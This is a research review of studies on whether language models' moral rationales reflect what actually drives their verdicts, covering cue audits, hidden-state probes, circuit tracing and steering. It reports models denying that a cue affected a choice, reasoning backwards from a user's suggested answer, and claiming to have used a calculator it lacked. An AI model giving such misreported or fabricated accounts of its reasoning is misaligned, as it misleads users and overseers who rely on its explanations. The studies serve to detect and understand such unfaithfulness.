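In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) added cues to moral choices they gave to DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B. The main task, which they call triage, is to choose which of two groups to save from death. Each group has one to ten people, and the groups differ in gender, age, wealth, handedness or nationality.

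The researchers ran every choice without a cue, with a cue favouring one group, and with the same cue reversed to favour the other. Five of the cues were single sentences: a survey result, the user's own preference, an appeal to the user's happiness, hearsay, or a remark about what a helpful assistant would do. For other cues, they told the model that it belonged to one of the groups, or showed it three earlier choices in which the favoured group won despite being smaller. They repeated each comparison eight times and swapped the order of the options in half the runs.

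They adapted two existing benchmarks in the same way. BBQ tests for social stereotypes with questions the text doesn't answer, such as who was forgetful. DailyDilemmas contains everyday conflicts, such as whether to play an important football match while injured. The cues favoured a social group in BBQ and a value, such as courage, in DailyDilemmas.

| | Triage | BBQ | DailyDilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
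| Average shift in the choice rate with a cue | 15.0 points | 17.7 points | 12.3 points |
| Average shift when rerunning the prompt without a cue | 1.1 points | 1.7 points | 2.5 points |
| Significant effects that went against the cue | 17.7% | 10.5% | 0.2% |

Some of the largest shifts were on BBQ questions about who did something good. DeepSeek without reasoning chose the older person 47% of the time. Adding one sentence about whom a helpful and thoughtful assistant would favour changed this to 2% or 95%, depending on whom it said the assistant would favour.

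To compare these shifts with the effect of meaningless edits, the researchers also replaced some cues with irrelevant sentences of similar form. For example, they replaced a sentence saying that people in a survey preferred saving one group with a sentence saying that this group listens to more jazz. In most of the model settings tested, the real cues had more than twice the effect of the irrelevant ones. The exception was Llama without reasoning, where the jazz sentence moved choices by 2.9 in log-odds and the survey sentence by only 1.6. A complete account of what moved that model's verdict would therefore sometimes have to include the irrelevant sentence.

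### What the models wrote about the cue

When the models reasoned before choosing, their chains of thought often named the cue. In one, DeepSeek wrote that saving six people is normally better than saving five, but that "the user's happiness is a factor". Blandfort and colleagues had another language model sort the triage chains of thought by whether the model followed the cue, claimed to ignore it, argued against it, left the matter open or didn't mention it. The reasoning roughly matched the choices in two of these groups. Choices moved most when the model wrote that it would follow the cue, and the median shift was zero when it argued against the cue.

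Some choices still shifted a lot when the chain of thought didn't mention the cue, which is less reassuring. Each comparison uses about eight runs with the cue and eight without, so the smaller shifts could be chance.

The researchers also looked at choices to save a group that was smaller by at least two people. When the prompt contained a cue, most chains of thought with an identifiable main reason gave the cue as that reason. This may overstate how often models mention cues in general, because a choice to save fewer people needs some explanation, while a model can omit a cue that tips a close decision without leaving an obvious gap.

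Reasoning also changed which cues worked. On triage, it reduced the effects of the user's preference, the emotional appeal and the assigned role by 65% on average, but more than tripled the effect of the three earlier choices. This may be because the models' chains of thought often treated the earlier choices as evidence of a hidden rule that the models were supposed to apply. Grok first wrote that the examples favoured right-handed people, then looked for a hypothesis that would make right-handed people worth more. A rationale that includes both steps names what moved the verdict. If Grok had given only the hypothesis, readers couldn't have told that it started from the pattern in the examples.

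### Verdicts that move against the cue

In some conditions, a cue favouring one group reliably made the model less likely to choose that group. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 saved the old 42% of the time. This fell to 11% when the user preferred the young, but it also fell to 26% when the user preferred the old. The same pattern appeared with ten rewordings of the user's preference. In a small pilot about visa applications, GPT-5.2 put applicants linked to a parish council first 89% of the time. When the prompt added that the office had usually put this group first, the rate dropped to 11%.

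Blandfort and colleagues tested whether models could report such reversals by asking, after the choice, whether anything in the prompt was an attempt to influence the model and, if so, whether it had affected the choice. In 78% of the trials from conditions with a significant reversal, the model identified the cue but wrote that it had made no difference.

This figure describes post-hoc explanations, so it doesn't measure how often chains of thought conceal a cue. It also comes mostly from GPT-5.2, which denied the effect in 83% of its reversals on triage and 75% on BBQ. DeepSeek had no reversals on BBQ and few on triage, and in 92% of its triage reversals it wrote that the cue had affected its choice.

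The share of answers that were false may be lower than 78%. In the age example, GPT-5.2 saved the young in 58 of every 100 runs without a cue and in 74 when the user preferred the old. If the cue only pushed choices towards the young, it changed 16 of those 74 choices. In the other 58, the model would have saved the young anyway, so a denial would be correct. The reversal is visible only across many runs, which a model answering a question about one run can't compare.

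It is also somewhat unclear what it means for a cue to "affect" a choice. A model may discount the user's preference because it looks discriminatory, overcorrect, and say it was not influenced. Many chains of thought that accompanied reversals on triage contained arguments about fairness. In one case, a model chose nine Nigerians over ten Americans to avoid favouring a nationality. Such a rationale describes a real response to the cue, even if the model would deny that the cue changed its choice.

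### Detecting a hint that the rationale leaves out

If a rationale doesn't mention a cue, the model's hidden states may still show that the cue mattered. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B, using multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, algebra, science and common sense. These tasks aren't moral dilemmas. The subject questions come from MMLU, which includes some on ethics, but the paper doesn't report results for those separately. The study therefore shows what probes can detect in hidden states, but not how models justify moral verdicts.

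Each question appeared once without a hint and once for each option with a hint towards that option. The hint was an expert's opinion, a label in the question's metadata, or an earlier answer that the prompt attributed to the model itself. Suppose a model answers A without a hint. If a hint towards B makes it answer B, the researchers call its reasoning "motivated". If it still answers A, it has resisted the hint. If the hint points to A and the model answers A, its answer is "aligned" with the hint.

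Resistance is easy to recognise from the chain of thought because the answer differs from the hint. Motivated and aligned responses are much harder to tell apart because both end in the hinted answer and may give the same reasons. For the expert and metadata hints, the researchers therefore discarded every chain of thought containing "hint", "expert" or "metadata" and trained probes on the remaining responses.

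They first checked whether the hidden state at the end of the reasoning still contained the hinted option. In Qwen and Gemma, a probe identified it more than 86% of the time, compared with 20 to 25% for guessing. Accuracy remained high when the model was about to give a different answer, so the hidden state must contain the hint separately from the answer. The answer could still explain part of the overall accuracy, because it matches the hint in many responses. When Qwen answered exam questions after an expert's hint, for example, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to chance in the middle and 95% at the end.

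A second set of probes was meant to distinguish motivated from aligned responses. For comparison, GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, read the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer, and judged whether the original model would have answered differently without the hint.

| When the probe reads the hidden state | What it has to distinguish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | Motivated from aligned responses | About as accurate as GPT-5 nano reading everything |
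| Before the reasoning | Motivated from all other responses | AUC of 0.65 to 0.82 |
| After the reasoning | Motivated from aligned responses | Much better than GPT-5 nano for Qwen and Gemma, slightly better for Llama |

The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on thousands of labelled responses by the same model, while GPT-5 nano was given only a description of the task. A stronger model, or one trained on the same examples, might extract more information from the text.

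It is also unclear what the probes detect. The hints pointed to every option in turn, so if a model usually answers correctly, the hinted option will mostly be right in aligned responses and wrong in motivated ones. A probe could then predict whether the hint changed the answer by detecting whether the model treats the hinted option as plausible, without detecting the hint's influence itself. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes use play any causal role.

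The method could be adapted to moral choices with cues like those in the triage task. There would be no correct option for the probe to detect, which removes one source of confusion. Moral choices may also be easier to sway, since hints changed more answers to commonsense questions than to algebra problems, where a calculation can rule out the hinted option. But moral verdicts often vary from run to run, so one pair of responses wouldn't be enough to label a rationale as motivated. The label would need to reflect how much the cue changed the rate of each verdict.

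### Reasons given before and after the verdict

The reasons a model gives also depend on whether it writes them before or after the verdict. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) tested a wide range of models on 640 variants of the trolley problem in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The groups varied in size and in their members' age, gender, social status and fitness. The models reasoned before deciding in one condition and explained their decision afterwards in the other.

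A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the reasons into 16 kinds. Eight were consequentialist, meaning that they appealed to outcomes, such as saving more lives or more years of life. The other eight were deontological, meaning that they appealed to duties or principles, such as treating people equally or protecting the vulnerable. The main measure is the difference between their shares:

gap = share of outcome-based reasons − share of duty-based reasons

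A gap of 1 means that all reasons concern outcomes, and a gap of −1 means that all concern duties. The researchers also calculated a utility score for choices between groups of unequal size, which is 1 if the model always saves the larger group and 0 if it always saves the single person.

| Average over all models | Reasons before the verdict | Reasons after the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, all dilemmas | 0.052 | 0.230 |
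| Gap, age | 0.364 | 0.576 |
| Gap, gender | −0.143 | −0.003 |
| Gap, social status | −0.042 | 0.103 |
| Gap, fitness | 0.028 | 0.243 |
| Utility score | 0.792 | 0.641 |

Samway and colleagues summarise this as duty-based reasons in chains of thought and outcome-based reasons in post-hoc explanations. The shift is clear, but the summary exaggerates it. The overall gap of 0.052 in chains of thought means that about 53% of the reasons there concerned outcomes, compared with about 62% in post-hoc explanations. Duty-based reasons were the majority only in chains of thought about gender and social status. The summary is even less accurate for models trained to reason. In five of six comparisons, these models gave a larger share of outcome-based reasons than similar ordinary models told to think step by step.

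The utility scores show that verdicts changed depending on whether the models reasoned before or after giving them, so the two sets of rationales often explain different verdicts. Deciding at once may involve a different process from deciding after a page of reasoning. Each rationale could be faithful to its own process, or both could be unfaithful. The data therefore don't support the conclusion that models decide on principle and then justify the verdict by its consequences, or that the chain of thought is a display of principle and the post-hoc explanation gives the real reasons.

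Classifying the reasons can't show whether they moved the verdict either, because an appeal to duty doesn't imply a particular choice. When models reasoned first, they gave more duty-based reasons but also saved the larger group more often. Equality counts as a duty-based reason, and models that appealed to it more often also tended to save more people. This makes sense if "every life has equal value" is the first step and counting the lives is the second.

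Samway and colleagues argue that chains of thought are more faithful than explanations given after the verdict. Across models, the share of each kind of reason generally correlated more strongly with the utility score when the reasons came before the verdict. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish causation. The correlation also compares whole models, so it can't show what produced a particular verdict. Training might make one model both mention numbers more often and choose to save more people, without the first causing the second.

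In every model, chains of thought contained more outcome-based reasons when the groups were unequal than when they were equal. This is better evidence that the rationales respond to the case. It would be expected if the models considered the number of lives, since that number favours neither group when they are the same size. But a model could also have learned that people mention numbers when the numbers differ.

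A direct test would start with dilemmas on which a model gives the same verdict in both orders. If the reason for saving a girl in the chain of thought is that she has more years ahead of her, and the reason in the post-hoc explanation is that the car must protect the vulnerable, the researcher could replace the old man in the other group with a healthy boy of the girl's age, and then with a boy who is also ill. A replacement that moves the verdict more than an irrelevant change does would favour one of the two rationales.

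### Lofty reasons for every dilemma

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue from the style of rationales that models may not be reasoning about moral problems at all. They gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the Heinz dilemma, in which a man considers stealing a drug to save his wife. Three language models then classified the responses using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through meeting social expectations and obeying rules, to applying abstract principles such as universal rights.

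The judges put 86% of more than 600 responses in the two highest stages, where the researchers place about 20% of people. They put only 10% at stage 4, which the researchers treat as typical of about half of people. The average stage varied little by dilemma (5.28 to 5.61) or type of prompt (5.20 to 5.61), and every model averaged between 5.0 and 6.0. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models to talk like people with mature moral judgement without the development that normally leads to it.

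The responses are uniform in stage, but the inference drawn from this is weak. Kasat and colleagues write that a system with identical outputs for different inputs isn't reasoning about the inputs, but the stage is only a coarse label for the outputs. Two responses at stage 5 can weigh different facts and reach opposite verdicts, just as a judge might write every ruling in the same elevated language and still decide each case on its facts.

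They also cite a correlation above 0.90 between stages on different dilemmas. They describe it as treating the models as subjects and the dilemmas as raters, in which case it measures whether the differences between models stay the same from dilemma to dilemma. The correlation would be just as high if the stolen-food dilemma lowered every model's stage by one. The narrow range of averages is better evidence of uniformity.

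The comparison with people has problems too. Language models don't grow up, so a model that reasons well need not pass through the stages of childhood or end up where most adults do. The highest stages also closely resemble what training rewards, as Kasat and colleagues concede. As a partial control, they point to Qwen3-30B Coder, which they say had less moral training and scored lower. It did use a sparser moral vocabulary, but its average stage was 5.33, higher than GPT-4o's 5.22 and Qwen3-32B's 5.00.

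A mismatch between a model's reasons and its actions would be more relevant to faithfulness. Kasat and colleagues report that some models gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for actions more typical of stage 3 or 4. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. Overall, reasons and actions were strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1).

But Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, and the same action can follow from reasons at any stage. Someone might refuse to steal the drug because they fear prison, respect the law, or hold a principle about what people owe each other, so refusing is not in itself a low-stage action. A plain contradiction would be more convincing, such as a model writing that a life always outweighs property and then advising the man not to steal. The researchers suggest a similar test for future work, using dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding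 reasons point to the wrong action.

If nearly every response appeals to dignity and rights, we learn almost nothing about a particular case from finding those words in the response. To learn whether they matter, we would have to change the facts. For example, if the drug worked only one time in ten, a model that weighs the wife's life against the theft should become less willing to recommend stealing, and its rationale should mention the poor odds.

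### What a mention or an omission can prove

Even a rationale that passes such a test may not describe how the model used the factor it mentions. In the triage task without cues, 38 of the sampled chains of thought gave saving more lives as the main reason for choosing the smaller group. DeepSeek wrote 36 of them, and it appears to have mixed up the two options. The number of lives may well have guided its reasoning, but the rationale doesn't explain the choice. A model can also cite the user's preference when it would have made the same choice anyway, or cite a survey as a reason to save the old when the survey made it less likely to save them.

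Omissions are just as hard to interpret. When Blandfort and colleagues added a false sum to the prompt (2 × 3 + 4/2 = 111), GPT-5.2 with reasoning became about 11 points less likely to save the poor and more likely to save the larger group. A rationale that doesn't mention the sum omits a cause of some of these verdicts. But it would be strange to call this concealment, because a false sum isn't a reason to save anyone, and its effect shows up only across many runs.

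A model conceals a cue's influence only if it represents that influence and this leads it to write a different reason. Probes like those of Mirtaheri and Belkin can show that a hint is still present in the hidden state when the rationale doesn't mention it, but not whether the hint changed the verdict through a computation that the model could also use when writing the rationale. Testing that requires tracing how the model produces both the verdict and the rationale.

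## Whether verdict and rationale use the same components

A model that answers "wrong" and then explains why could produce its verdict and rationale in three ways. The same components could evaluate the act, with both outputs depending on the result. The model could instead build the rationale from the verdict it has already written, by attending to the word "wrong" and producing reasons that usually accompany it. Or separate components could produce the two outputs, each starting from the description of the act.

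A model could produce the same sentence condemning mocking a crying child "because it adds to the child's distress" in three ways. The verdict and rationale might share components that register the distress and make both "wrong" and this reason more likely. The model might instead build the reason from the written verdict, for which it needs only the topic and the word "wrong". Or some heads might produce "wrong" in response to "mocking", while separate ones retrieve what people usually say about children who cry.

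Most models probably mix these arrangements, so the question is how much each contributes. Even when a verdict and its rationale share a process, the rationale may not be faithful. The located heads contribute to every kind of evaluation that Liga and colleagues tested. If the verdict and rationale shared only those heads, both could depend on a signal that something is bad, while the specific reason came from stock phrases.

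A chain of thought comes before the final verdict, so the model has no finished verdict to copy when writing it. But the model may begin with a remark such as "this is generally unacceptable" and then write reasons that fit the remark. The reasons can also influence the verdict.

### Inserting the opposite verdict

Suppose a researcher removes ten heads, and the verdict changes from "wrong" to "acceptable" while the rationale changes from condemning the act to defending it. The ten heads may serve both outputs, or they may affect only the verdict. In the second case, the rationale still changes because every token after "acceptable" can attend to it, and the rest of the model can produce a defence without those heads. The change in both outputs therefore doesn't show whether they share components.

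To test whether the rationale depends on the written verdict or on the description of the act, a researcher can leave the model intact, replace "wrong" with "acceptable" in its answer, and let it continue from "because". The hidden states for the description stay the same, since later tokens can't affect earlier ones. If the model now defends the act as readily as it would have condemned it, the written verdict determines which side the rationale takes. If it still mentions the child's distress or retracts the verdict, the description must also influence the rationale.

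Inserting a verdict doesn't distinguish a shared process from separate components, because in both cases the rationale responds to the act. For that, the researcher has to remove the verdict's components while keeping the word "wrong" in the text. The table gives invented figures for the share of rationales that condemn the act:

| | Shared process | Built from the written verdict | Separate components |
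|---|---|---|---|
| Model intact, "wrong" in the text | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Model intact, "acceptable" inserted | 60% | 5% | 60% |
| Verdict's components removed, "wrong" kept | 70% | 95% | 95% |

If C is the share of condemning rationales, two differences summarise the result:

effect of the written word = C(intact, "wrong") − C(intact, "acceptable")

direct effect of the components = C(intact, "wrong") − C(removed, "wrong")

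In the example, the written word has an effect of 90 points when the rationale depends on it entirely, and 35 points in the other two arrangements. The components have a direct effect of 25 points in the shared process and none otherwise.

A large effect of the written word may show only that the word can override the model's evaluation, not that it usually produces the rationale. Training rewards consistent answers, so a model may defend an inserted verdict even if it would normally have drawn its reasons from the act. A fluent defence of mocking a crying child would be more revealing than a fluent defence of either verdict on lying to protect a friend, which has good arguments on both sides. The researcher should also insert the verdict that the model would have given anyway, to check that the insertion itself doesn't disturb the rationale.

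Cox and colleagues ran the opposite test. They corrupted the chain of thought and examined the verdict. Their result shows how much the reasons can change the verdict, but leaves open how far a written verdict determines the reasons.

### Traced cases from arithmetic and medicine

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report the closest cases in which researchers have traced a model's answer and compared it with the model's explanation, though none of the cases discussed here is moral. Their paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. To make the model's steps readable, they trained a second network with 30 million features to stand in for its feed-forward neurons. They drew attribution graphs, which show how strongly each active feature contributes to other features and to the next word, and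 tested the main links by suppressing features in the original model.

In one case, the model added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92, and another computed that it ended in 5 from the final digits, 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. When the user asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The part about the ones resembles the model's computation, but the graph contains no carrying and no separate addition of the tens.

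Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, while training on correct answers shapes the circuits that add. This fits the idea of separate components. But the researchers traced how the model produced the answer 95, not how it produced the explanation, so the model may also have relied on the written answer when explaining. The conversation already contained 36, 59 and 95, which is enough to describe the school method. Replacing the written answer with 94 before asking for the explanation would help to settle this. If the explanation then ended in 94, the model would have fitted it to the text, and if it ended in 95, the model would have worked out the sum again.

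*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also suggests that describing their own workings is a separate skill that models have to learn. In one test, models had to predict how their output would change if part of the input were missing. Llama-3.1-8B gave exactly the right answer 8% of the time without special training and 64% with it. But it also reached 58% when it was trained to predict the behaviour of a different model, Qwen3-8B. Most of its success may therefore come from learning how models generally respond, and only a little from access to its own processes.

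In another of Lindsey and colleagues' cases, the model works backwards from an answer the user has suggested. The model has to multiply cos(23423) by 5, but it can't calculate the cosine directly. The user says they worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model writes 0.8 for the cosine. In the graph, this number comes from dividing the user's 4 by the 5 that the model is about to multiply by. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved the response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's steps consistently led to the new one.

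The user's 4 plays the same role as a verdict already in the text, so changing it is an arithmetic version of the inserted-verdict test. Lindsey and colleagues also asked for the square root of 0.64, which the model can find from the square root of 64. The graph showed the model using this method, and misleading suggestions from the user didn't change the result, although the model sometimes hesitated. When the cosine problem came with no suggested answer, the model apparently guessed, but wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have.

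In a medical case, the model's answer and explanation look more like products of a shared process. The prompt describes a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asks which other symptom to check. The model answers "visual disturbances" and explains that the symptoms suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, but features for it are active before the model answers. Suppressing them changed the most likely answer to decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder problems, which the model also represented.

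The rationale therefore names a diagnosis that helped produce the answer. It is less certain that the same features also produced the rationale, because the model could have inferred preeclampsia again from the symptoms and the words "visual disturbances". One could test this by suppressing the features while keeping "visual disturbances" in the text, and checking whether the rationale still names preeclampsia.

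Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the graphs they present are selected successes. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they can show that information from the suggested 4 reaches the written 0.8, but not why the model attended to the 4. This matters for moral rationales because a model that builds a rationale from its written verdict has to attend to that verdict.

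The method could still be useful for a moral case. Suppose a user describes reporting a colleague's theft and says they have already decided that reporting it was wrong. A graph for the model's first reason could show whether that reason draws mainly on features for the theft and its consequences or on features for the user's conclusion. Changing the user's conclusion but not the facts would then test the graph, as changing the suggested answer did in the cosine problem.

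### Rationales written under steering

Cox and colleagues steered models towards the incorrect answer, then used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to check the reasoning in responses where the answer had changed. It judged whether the reasoning contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed from it. The researchers call a false premise that supports the new answer "confabulation", true premises with an unsupported conclusion "non-entailment", and reasoning that fails on both counts "hallucination".

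The paper plots the rates of these failures for each task but prints no figures for Social Chemistry, the moral task. It does give counts for a sample of 200 responses from all the tasks:

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | 5 (sound) | 40 (non-entailment) |
| At least one premise false | 47 (confabulation) | 108 (hallucination) |

So over half of the sample fails on both counts. These proportions depend on the steering strengths the researchers tried, because stronger steering made hallucination more common. The judge also wasn't fully reliable, giving the same label to 81.5% of the responses when it classified the same 200 again.

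Qwen2.5-1.5B confabulated in a moral verdict about "telling on people", which it had originally called inappropriate. After a weak push towards "yes", it equated telling on people with whistleblowing, which it called commendable, and concluded that it was appropriate. After a much stronger push, Qwen2.5-3B approved of "wishing that you were disabled" in a largely incoherent text that included an invented word. This second example is better evidence that the push damaged the model than that verdict and rationale are linked.

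"Confabulation" is also a less clear label for moral responses than for logical ones. In a puzzle about three golfers, the prompt stated that Mel had finished above Ada, and the model wrote the opposite, which is plainly false. Whether telling on people counts as whistleblowing is more debatable, since it depends on what one is telling and to whom. The judge was given the answer the dataset counted as correct, which may have made it more likely to treat a debatable description as a false premise.

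The reasoning came first in these responses, so the push must have affected the reasons before the model gave its answer, and the model can't have built the false premises from a finished verdict. This fits a shared process in which the direction feeds both the rationale and the verdict. However, the researchers pushed at every token, so they may have altered two separate processes at once. An early phrase such as "generally seen as commendable" could also have guided the rest of the text.

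Non-entailment, where the answer doesn't follow from the written reasoning, suggests that the model reaches the answer by a partly separate route. In another puzzle, the model correctly worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, then accepted the statement that the sports car was the newest. Cox and colleagues take such cases as evidence that steering can change the answer without going through the written reasoning. But steering also acted on the answer itself, so these responses don't show that the model would bypass its written reasoning without steering.

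If the verdict still changed when steering stopped before the answer, the altered reasoning or the information left over from it must have carried the effect. Steering only at the answer would test whether the verdict can change while the reasons stay the same. Cox and colleagues examined only responses in which the answer changed, so they would have missed cases in which steering altered the rationale but not the verdict. Classifying the other responses would help identify these cases.

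### The ethical framework a rationale uses

A rationale often relies on an ethical framework, a general theory of what makes acts right. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, studied which frameworks appear at each stage of a rationale and whether one can read them from the model's hidden states. They had models reason in four steps before answering questions from three moral benchmarks. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then divided 100 points among five frameworks for each step: duties, consequences, character, and two theories that base morality on agreements between people.

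In GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, the leading framework changed in 55 to 58% of transitions between steps, and only 16 to 18% of the rationales kept the same one throughout. These figures make the rationales look more erratic than they are, because a small change in emphasis can count as a switch. The most common leading framework at each step averaged only 24 to 29 points, when an even split would give each framework 20.

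For the two open-weight models, Llama and Qwen, Huang and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state at the end of each written step. A probe had to predict how the points were divided, and the researchers measured its error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ over frameworks of y log(y / ŷ)

Here y is a framework's actual share and ŷ is its predicted share. A perfect prediction has an error of 0. If there were only two frameworks, with actual shares of 0.6 and 0.4, predicting 0.5 for each would give an error of about 0.02.

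| | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer | 63 of 81 | 17 of 81 |
| Error at that layer | 0.123 | 0.137 |
| Error of a prediction based only on the step number | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| Layers within 0.005 of the lowest error | 26 | 14 |

The two models' best layers are far apart, but many other layers are almost as good, so neither model seems to store the framework in one place. The probes read each hidden state after the model had written the step. If the step had just mentioned a duty, the probe could detect that word or its topic, even if the framework had no part in the verdict. Detecting the framework at the start of each step would be better evidence that it guides what the model writes next.

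The steering results don't settle this either. The researchers calculated a direction from the difference in average hidden states between rationales that kept one framework and rationales that switched, and added it at the best layer while the models wrote. With steering, the accuracy advantage of consistent rationales over switching ones grew from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen, but in Llama a 1.3-point advantage became a 0.2-point disadvantage. Only the steered models ran in a compressed 4-bit form, so the compression may account for some of these small changes.

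In a separate calculation, Huang and colleagues added the direction to stored hidden states and measured how much less switching the probes predicted. The largest estimated reductions were 6.7% at layer 6 of Llama and 8.9% at layer 1 of Qwen, far from the layers where the probes worked best. The models wrote no new text in this test, so it doesn't show that steering at those layers would change a rationale.

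An experiment with six OpenAI models offers some behavioural evidence that the framework used in a rationale is linked to the verdict. The models' verdicts matched the benchmark labels 60.8% of the time when they reasoned in steps and could use any framework, but 53.4% of the time when they had to use a single framework. The reasons may have changed the verdicts, but the instruction to adopt a framework could also have changed them directly.

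Huang and colleagues report "faithfulness" scores of 0.185 to 0.191, which measure whether a rationale's transitions between frameworks are justified, according to GPT-OSS-120B. The term could easily mislead readers, because the scores don't test whether the rationale reflects the process that produced the verdict. A rationale could move smoothly from duties to consequences without describing anything that affected the answer.

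The score is hard to interpret even as a measure of transitions. Rationales with no switch automatically score 1. If the averages include them, they contribute about 0.17 to the average on their own, and rationales with at least one switch must score close to zero. Yet human annotators found the detected transitions logically justified in 94% of 90 judgements. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the transitions make no sense.

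### Heads in common, feed-forward units apart

In a second study of ethical frameworks, *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) intervened on specific components of Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and Yi-1.5-6B-Chat. They looked for layers where the same attention heads carry information about both utilitarianism (a form of consequentialism) and duty-based deontology, but different feed-forward units process the two.

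To find the heads, the researchers trained a probe on each head's output, using questions about duties and questions about pleasant outcomes from the ETHICS benchmark, and kept the heads whose probes predicted the answers to both kinds of question. They assigned each feed-forward unit to a framework by how closely its input weights align with the output vector of the word "utilitarianism" or "deontology". They measured the overlap between the two sets of units by dividing the number in both sets by the number in at least one. For example, if each set has 100 units and they share 20, the overlap is 20/180, or 0.11.

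At layers with shared heads and little overlap between the units, the researchers blocked the heads' influence on the units belonging only to the unwanted framework. The other units still received the heads' output as usual. The models then discussed everyday moral conflicts from Reddit, beginning with "From a". The table gives the probability of "utilitarianism" next, as a share of the combined probability of the two framework words:

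| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B | Yi-1.5-6B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 62% | 81% | 58% |
| Deontological units blocked | 84% | 61% | 89% |
| Utilitarian units blocked | 20% | 15% | 16% |

Five of the six interventions had the intended effect. In the sixth, Vicuna named utilitarianism less often after Yuan and colleagues blocked its deontological units. They describe this as a milder response, but it was the opposite of the intended effect. The intervention also isn't especially narrow, since the units specific to each framework make up, on average, 15 to 26% of a layer.

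These scores measure which framework the answer names, not what the model recommends. A model could begin "From a deontological perspective" instead of "From a utilitarian perspective" and still recommend returning the money. If so, the intervention would have changed only how the model presents its verdict. If the recommendation also changed, the units might contribute to both the framework named and the recommendation, or the recommendation might have changed because the model had already named a different framework.

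One could test this by comparing the recommendations with and without the intervention, then repeating the comparison with the name of the framework fixed in the text. If the recommendations still changed, the change couldn't come from the name alone. The best cases would be conflicts in which the right act differs between the two theories. A case like returning a lost wallet would be less useful, because that seems right under both.

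### Removing the verdict's heads and reading the rationale

A brief search found no study that removes the components behind a moral verdict and then examines the rationale. Such an experiment would have to locate the components behind the verdict and those behind the rationale, measure how much the two sets overlap, and remove each set while measuring both outputs.

For the verdict, researchers can patch each head between the two versions of a minimal pair, as Liga and colleagues did. For the rationale, both versions should contain the same written verdict, so that copying it can't explain any difference. One pair could be "Lying to save innocent lives" and "Lying to save your public face", each followed by "is wrong because the lie". The researchers would then compare two continuations of equal length, such as "deceives people" and "protects people":

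Q = log P("deceives people") − log P("protects people")

rationale gap = Q(public face) − Q(innocent lives)

If the model builds its reasons entirely from the word "wrong", the gap in Q between the two acts should be close to zero. A positive gap means the act still influences the reason. Both continuations describe what the lie does to people, so the measure depends less on topic than a comparison between lying and another wrong, such as theft, would. To find the heads that contribute to the rationale, researchers would look for those whose patched activity changes Q most.

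Real rationales vary in length, which makes it difficult to average a head's effect across examples. Haklay and colleagues address this with schemas, which divide every prompt into the same sequence of labelled parts. In their example, "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject, although they differ in length. They add up a connection's effects within each part and then average over the prompts. For moral responses, the parts could be the act, the verdict and each reason. This would show whether a head matters while the model reads the act, when it gives its verdict or only once it starts explaining.

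The overlap between the two sets needs a baseline. If each set contained ten heads chosen at random from 512, the expected number in common would be

10 × 10 / 512 ≈ 0.2

About 82% of such pairs of sets would share no head, 17% would share one, and 1.4% would share two or more, so three shared heads would be far more than chance predicts. But if both searches picked heads only from the same four layers, with 32 heads each, the expected overlap would rise to 100/128, or about 0.8 heads. Some heads also matter for nearly any sentence, so as a baseline the researchers should measure how many verdict heads are also used for an unrelated explanation, such as why a cake didn't rise. Running the verdict search separately on each half of the prompt pairs would show how much overlap to expect when the task is identical.

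Overlap alone can't show what the heads do for each output, so the researchers would then mean-ablate each set and measure both gaps. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) provides a model for this step. It removes the circuit for one task and measures the loss of accuracy on every other task. For verdicts and rationales, with the written verdict held fixed, the outcomes would suggest different arrangements:

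| Removing the verdict's heads weakens | Removing the rationale's heads weakens | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both outputs | Both outputs | A shared process |
| Only the verdict | Only the rationale | Separate components |
| Both outputs | Only the rationale | The verdict's heads feed the rationale, which also needs its own |
| Only the verdict | Both outputs | The two outputs share earlier steps, and the verdict's heads come after the split |
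| Neither output | Neither output | The sets are too small, or other components compensate |

If there is no rationale gap to begin with, but freely written rationales follow whatever verdict the researchers insert, the model probably builds its reasons from the written verdict. A rationale gap should count as weakened only if it shrinks more than it does when random heads are removed from the same layers. The researchers would also need to check that the model can still explain the failed cake, because removing heads that help with any explanation would make separate verdict and rationale processes look like one.

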